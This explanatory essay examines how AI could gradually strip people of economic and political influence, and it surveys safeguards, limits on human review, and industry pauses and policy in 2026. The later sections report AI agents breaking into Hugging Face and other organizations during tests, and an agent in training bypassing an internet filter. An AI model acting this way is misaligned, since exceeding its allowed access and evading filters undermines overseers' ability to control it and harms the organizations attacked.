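In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives complaints more time to work. Both responses can complete a balancing loop. For example, when a shop's service declines, customers leave or complain, and the owner improves the service.

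This loop works only if the organization suffers when people stop cooperating. Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railway's service stayed poor even as trucks took its freight. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers put little pressure on its managers. The customers who left first were also the ones who would have been most likely to complain if they had stayed.

Workers have influence when a strike is expensive for their employer. Suppose a warehouse earns $1 million a week and its workers want a raise that would cost $5 million a year. If a strike closes the warehouse, the owner loses as much in five weeks as the raise would cost in a year. If agents and robots can maintain 80 percent of the earnings, the strike has to last 25 weeks to cause the same loss, and many workers would run out of savings first.

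Partial automation can increase workers' influence, because people who still do an essential task can stop everything else. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days and won a raise of about 62 percent over six years. Their new contract also restricts automation. Such workers keep their influence only until machines can do their task, so they could grow more powerful for years and then lose that power quickly.

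Rulers, too, have made concessions to people they needed. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed taxes to pay for a war. Soldiers and officials can also refuse to act. In October 1989, East German commanders in Leipzig held their forces back from some 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

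*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose so many of these kinds of influence that they no longer control their own societies, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, and unintentionally because the institutions need their work and spending. For example, about 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labor, and most of what the economy produces is for consumers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this unintended influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

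AI would weaken people's influence as workers and as consumers. A company that can use agents has less to fear from a strike, and people without wages have less to spend. This loss of influence could begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers who expect automation have less reason to invest in training. AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives, for instance by helping companies find content that people cannot stop watching.

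The spread of harmful ideas has had a natural limit, because an idea that ruined the people who held it lost its supporters. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, a harmful one could survive without human supporters. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users' posts and news coverage about Sydney became training data, and models from other companies could later imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small, but see Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

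Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and to staff armies, police forces and offices. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI for advice and for drafting and interpreting laws.

These losses could reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on AI, and looser rules then make it richer. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, people regain an income, but they rely on the government for it at a time when the government no longer needs their taxes.

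Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. If output grows twentyfold while people's share falls from all of it to a tenth, people have twice as much as before but direct only a tenth of the economy. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues offer some ways to slow the process but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

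### Evidence from states that live on oil

Institutions have often made concessions to people they needed, but it is harder to find out what happens when they stop needing them. Oil-rich governments are the closest comparison, because they can pay their bills without taxing citizens much. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy argued that oil money made such "rentier states" independent of their citizens and better able to bribe or coerce opponents, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

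Much of the later research supports him. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also linked oil to less democracy. The best-supported effect is that oil helps autocracies survive, while the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is weaker.

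If oil money frees governments from needing their citizens, losing it should make governments more responsive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this in 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Because democracy was spreading in many places at the time, the paper also compared each country with the average trend among the oil producers. After 15 years, democracy scores had risen about 9 points out of 100 relative to that trend, and about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980.

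In the countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10 percent of national output within ten years of the peak. Pro-democracy protests increased, and elections became more competitive. This fits the idea that governments ran short of money to buy support, but Andersen and colleagues are cautious about the cause. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

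Researchers still dispute the link between oil and autocracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, looked at changes within countries rather than differences between them, and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined that analysis and argued that oil became an obstacle to democracy mainly after the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and took revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, used better data on where governments got their money and also found support for a political resource curse.

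Smith and Waldner think oil hinders democracy mostly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and oil may even have helped some new democracies last. A country's institutions and political alliances seem to matter a great deal. If AI works like oil, it may be more likely to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies.

AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it might replace soldiers and officials as well as pay for them, while oil can only pay for them. Its effect could also be weaker, because oil revenue often goes straight to the government, while profits from AI go first to companies and their owners, who have the means to resist a government that takes too much.

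### What critics say, and how Kulveit and his co-authors reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people do not have to work to own things. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people rather than slip away from everyone. He guesses that disempowerment of all people by AI that follows its developers' intentions is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

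Davidson recognizes that his objection gives little reassurance to anyone outside the small group. He finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while a few kept it.

Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it looks, because it depends on a government willing to enforce it. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but that this protection disappears if nobody needs human work. Kulveit also argued that people can keep formal control after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another participant objected that kings lost their power through executions and revolutions, not through a quiet, gradual decline.

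Votes do not depend on work either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people, for example, can have considerable political influence without doing paid work. But workers also have reason to protect pensions, because they expect to retire one day. A vote also achieves little unless officials, courts and police carry out the result, and Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this part of government.

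AI could also make citizens more powerful. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. Such a system could explain how a long bill would affect its user's family. Whether this helps depends on how well the system serves its user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, warns that AI can distort people's view of reality or lead them to judgments that are not really their own. Even then, teams of people and AI might outcompete people without AI, so economic success alone would not correct the problem.

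Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only reinforcing loops and leave out the resistance that would slow them. People also respond to harm they expect, so protests and new laws could arrive before most of it occurs. Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss how institutions check one another and why those checks might fail. But they do not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and the outcome depends on that.

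Whether people can replace the influence they lose also depends on how fast the change happens. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that companies can use AI to reorganize work faster than workers can organize a response. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and correct it, possibly with AI's help. Kolt and colleagues argue that, as with a pandemic, people who wait to learn more may act too late to make a difference. Waiting is therefore riskier for changes that are hard to reverse, such as automating an army, than for changes to office work.

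Not everyone thinks the loss of influence would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) online post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared this loss to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, a decline few people regret. The comparison is reassuring only if people share in the new wealth and keep their legal rights.

Nobody has yet measured a case in which AI replaced people's work, those people then lost influence, and institutions became less responsive as a result. Employment data show at most the beginning of the first step. Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting the later steps by measuring AI's share of national output, how many major company decisions AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision.

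### Limits that people can build in

People used to limit feedback loops partly by being slow, cautious and different from one another. Rules can replace some of these effects, although each rule has a drawback.

Halts and rate limits add delay. English Wikipedia, where volunteers run many programs that edit articles, has used rate limits for years. Its policy has suggested that programs doing non-urgent work make about one edit every ten seconds. At that rate, a faulty program that nobody notices for an hour would make 360 bad edits, instead of 36,000 at ten edits a second. But rate limits also delay useful corrections, and a program that removes vandalism works best when it acts at once. Rate limits therefore suit reinforcing loops best, since delay can make a balancing loop overshoot.

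Spending and quantity limits reduce a loop's gain when the response is large. If 1,000 hospitals each limit their agents to $5,000 of gloves a day, a false rumor of a shortage can cause at most $5 million of orders a day. In a real emergency, the same limit could leave a hospital short until somebody raised it. Order caps have reduced costs in simulated supply chains, but real buyers have a reason to get around them. In 2016, the US Congress banned software that evades limits on how many tickets one customer can buy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first enforced the law in 2021, against three brokers it accused of using hundreds of fake accounts.

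Using different systems can make responses less similar. Aircraft makers install flight computers with different hardware and software so that one error is less likely to disable them all. But systems developed independently can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately. Across a million test cases, different versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain. AI models that learn from overlapping data may have more in common than those programs did, so using several of them may give less protection than expected.

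Identification and liability make a person or company responsible for what an agent does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability gives owners a reason to be careful, but it usually applies after the damage is done, and only if someone can trace the agent to an owner who can pay.

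Even an agent's owner may not quickly recognize the agent as its own. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI could have found out sooner if the agents had identified their owner, but identification also reduces users' privacy, and criminals would avoid it.

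Who can impose these limits depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organization controls, systems in which several organizations share rules, and systems on the open internet, which has no central authority. A hospital can cap its own agent's spending immediately, but a cap for every hospital would require an agreement or a law.

Making a loop safer does not necessarily restore people's influence. A laid-off worker, for example, gains no bargaining power when an agent has to wait ten seconds between actions. Laws can restore some influence by requiring institutions to ask for permission again. The US Constitution lets Congress fund the army for at most two years at a time, so the army regularly needs the approval of elected representatives. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly proposes that governments' emergency AI systems shut down automatically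 after a set period. But a useful system could then stop because politicians failed to agree.

### Why people cannot approve every action

The simplest safeguard would be to have a person approve everything an agent does. If a company's agents took 10,000 actions a day and a careful check took 30 seconds, the checks would take 83 hours a day, enough to keep more than ten people busy full time. Reviewers who hurry miss more. If they did only as well as Claude Code's users, they would catch 13.6 percent of harmful actions.

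Checking a random sample of actions takes less time than checking them all. If a fault affects 2 percent of actions, a sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one example. But if only one of the day's 10,000 actions is harmful, the sample has just a 2 percent chance of including it.

It therefore makes sense to save most human attention for actions that nobody can undo. If these made up 0.8 percent of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, the company would have 80 a day, and one person could spend six minutes on each. But that person could still miss a large change made up of many small, reversible actions. Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments may also need automated oversight, despite its risks. An automated reviewer has to be different enough from the agents to avoid making the same mistakes.

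### When AI companies stopped their own training

In 2026, people repeatedly interrupted the loop in which AI helps improve AI. Most of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The table summarizes three interruptions.

| Company | What had happened | What the company stopped | How long the pause lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
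| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28 |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
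| OpenAI, announced by September 25 | An agent in training had bypassed an internet filter | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

After the first pause, the work went ahead. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) says the large training run restarted on August 28. On September 3, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, although it had rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules.

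Reports give different causes for the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's account, attributed it to an agent that got past the filter on September 20 and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests. If the newsletter therandomarchivist is right that OpenAI rated a newer Astra model in November, at least some testing had resumed by then.

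These pauses show that people could still stop the loop, because the training ran on computers the companies controlled. But each company made the decision itself, without an order from a court or regulator, and did so after agents had escaped their limits. OpenAI announced its August pause five weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended.

A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, within a week of OpenAI's second pause. Competition can make companies less willing to pause at all. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

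Agreements between companies could reduce this pressure. In his September essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

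### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

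The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could still help by telling a board about a problem that managers had missed or hidden. But the accord gives the government no power to fine a company that ignores the auditor, or to stop a training run. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord, but that case would be about deception rather than the safety of the company's AI.

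Trump had also promised not to "stifle" AI, so his administration is less likely to turn the accord into strict rules. The European Union has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does have legal force. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If OpenAI's annual revenue is near $70 billion, as Axios reported, the larger fine equals less than half an hour of its sales.
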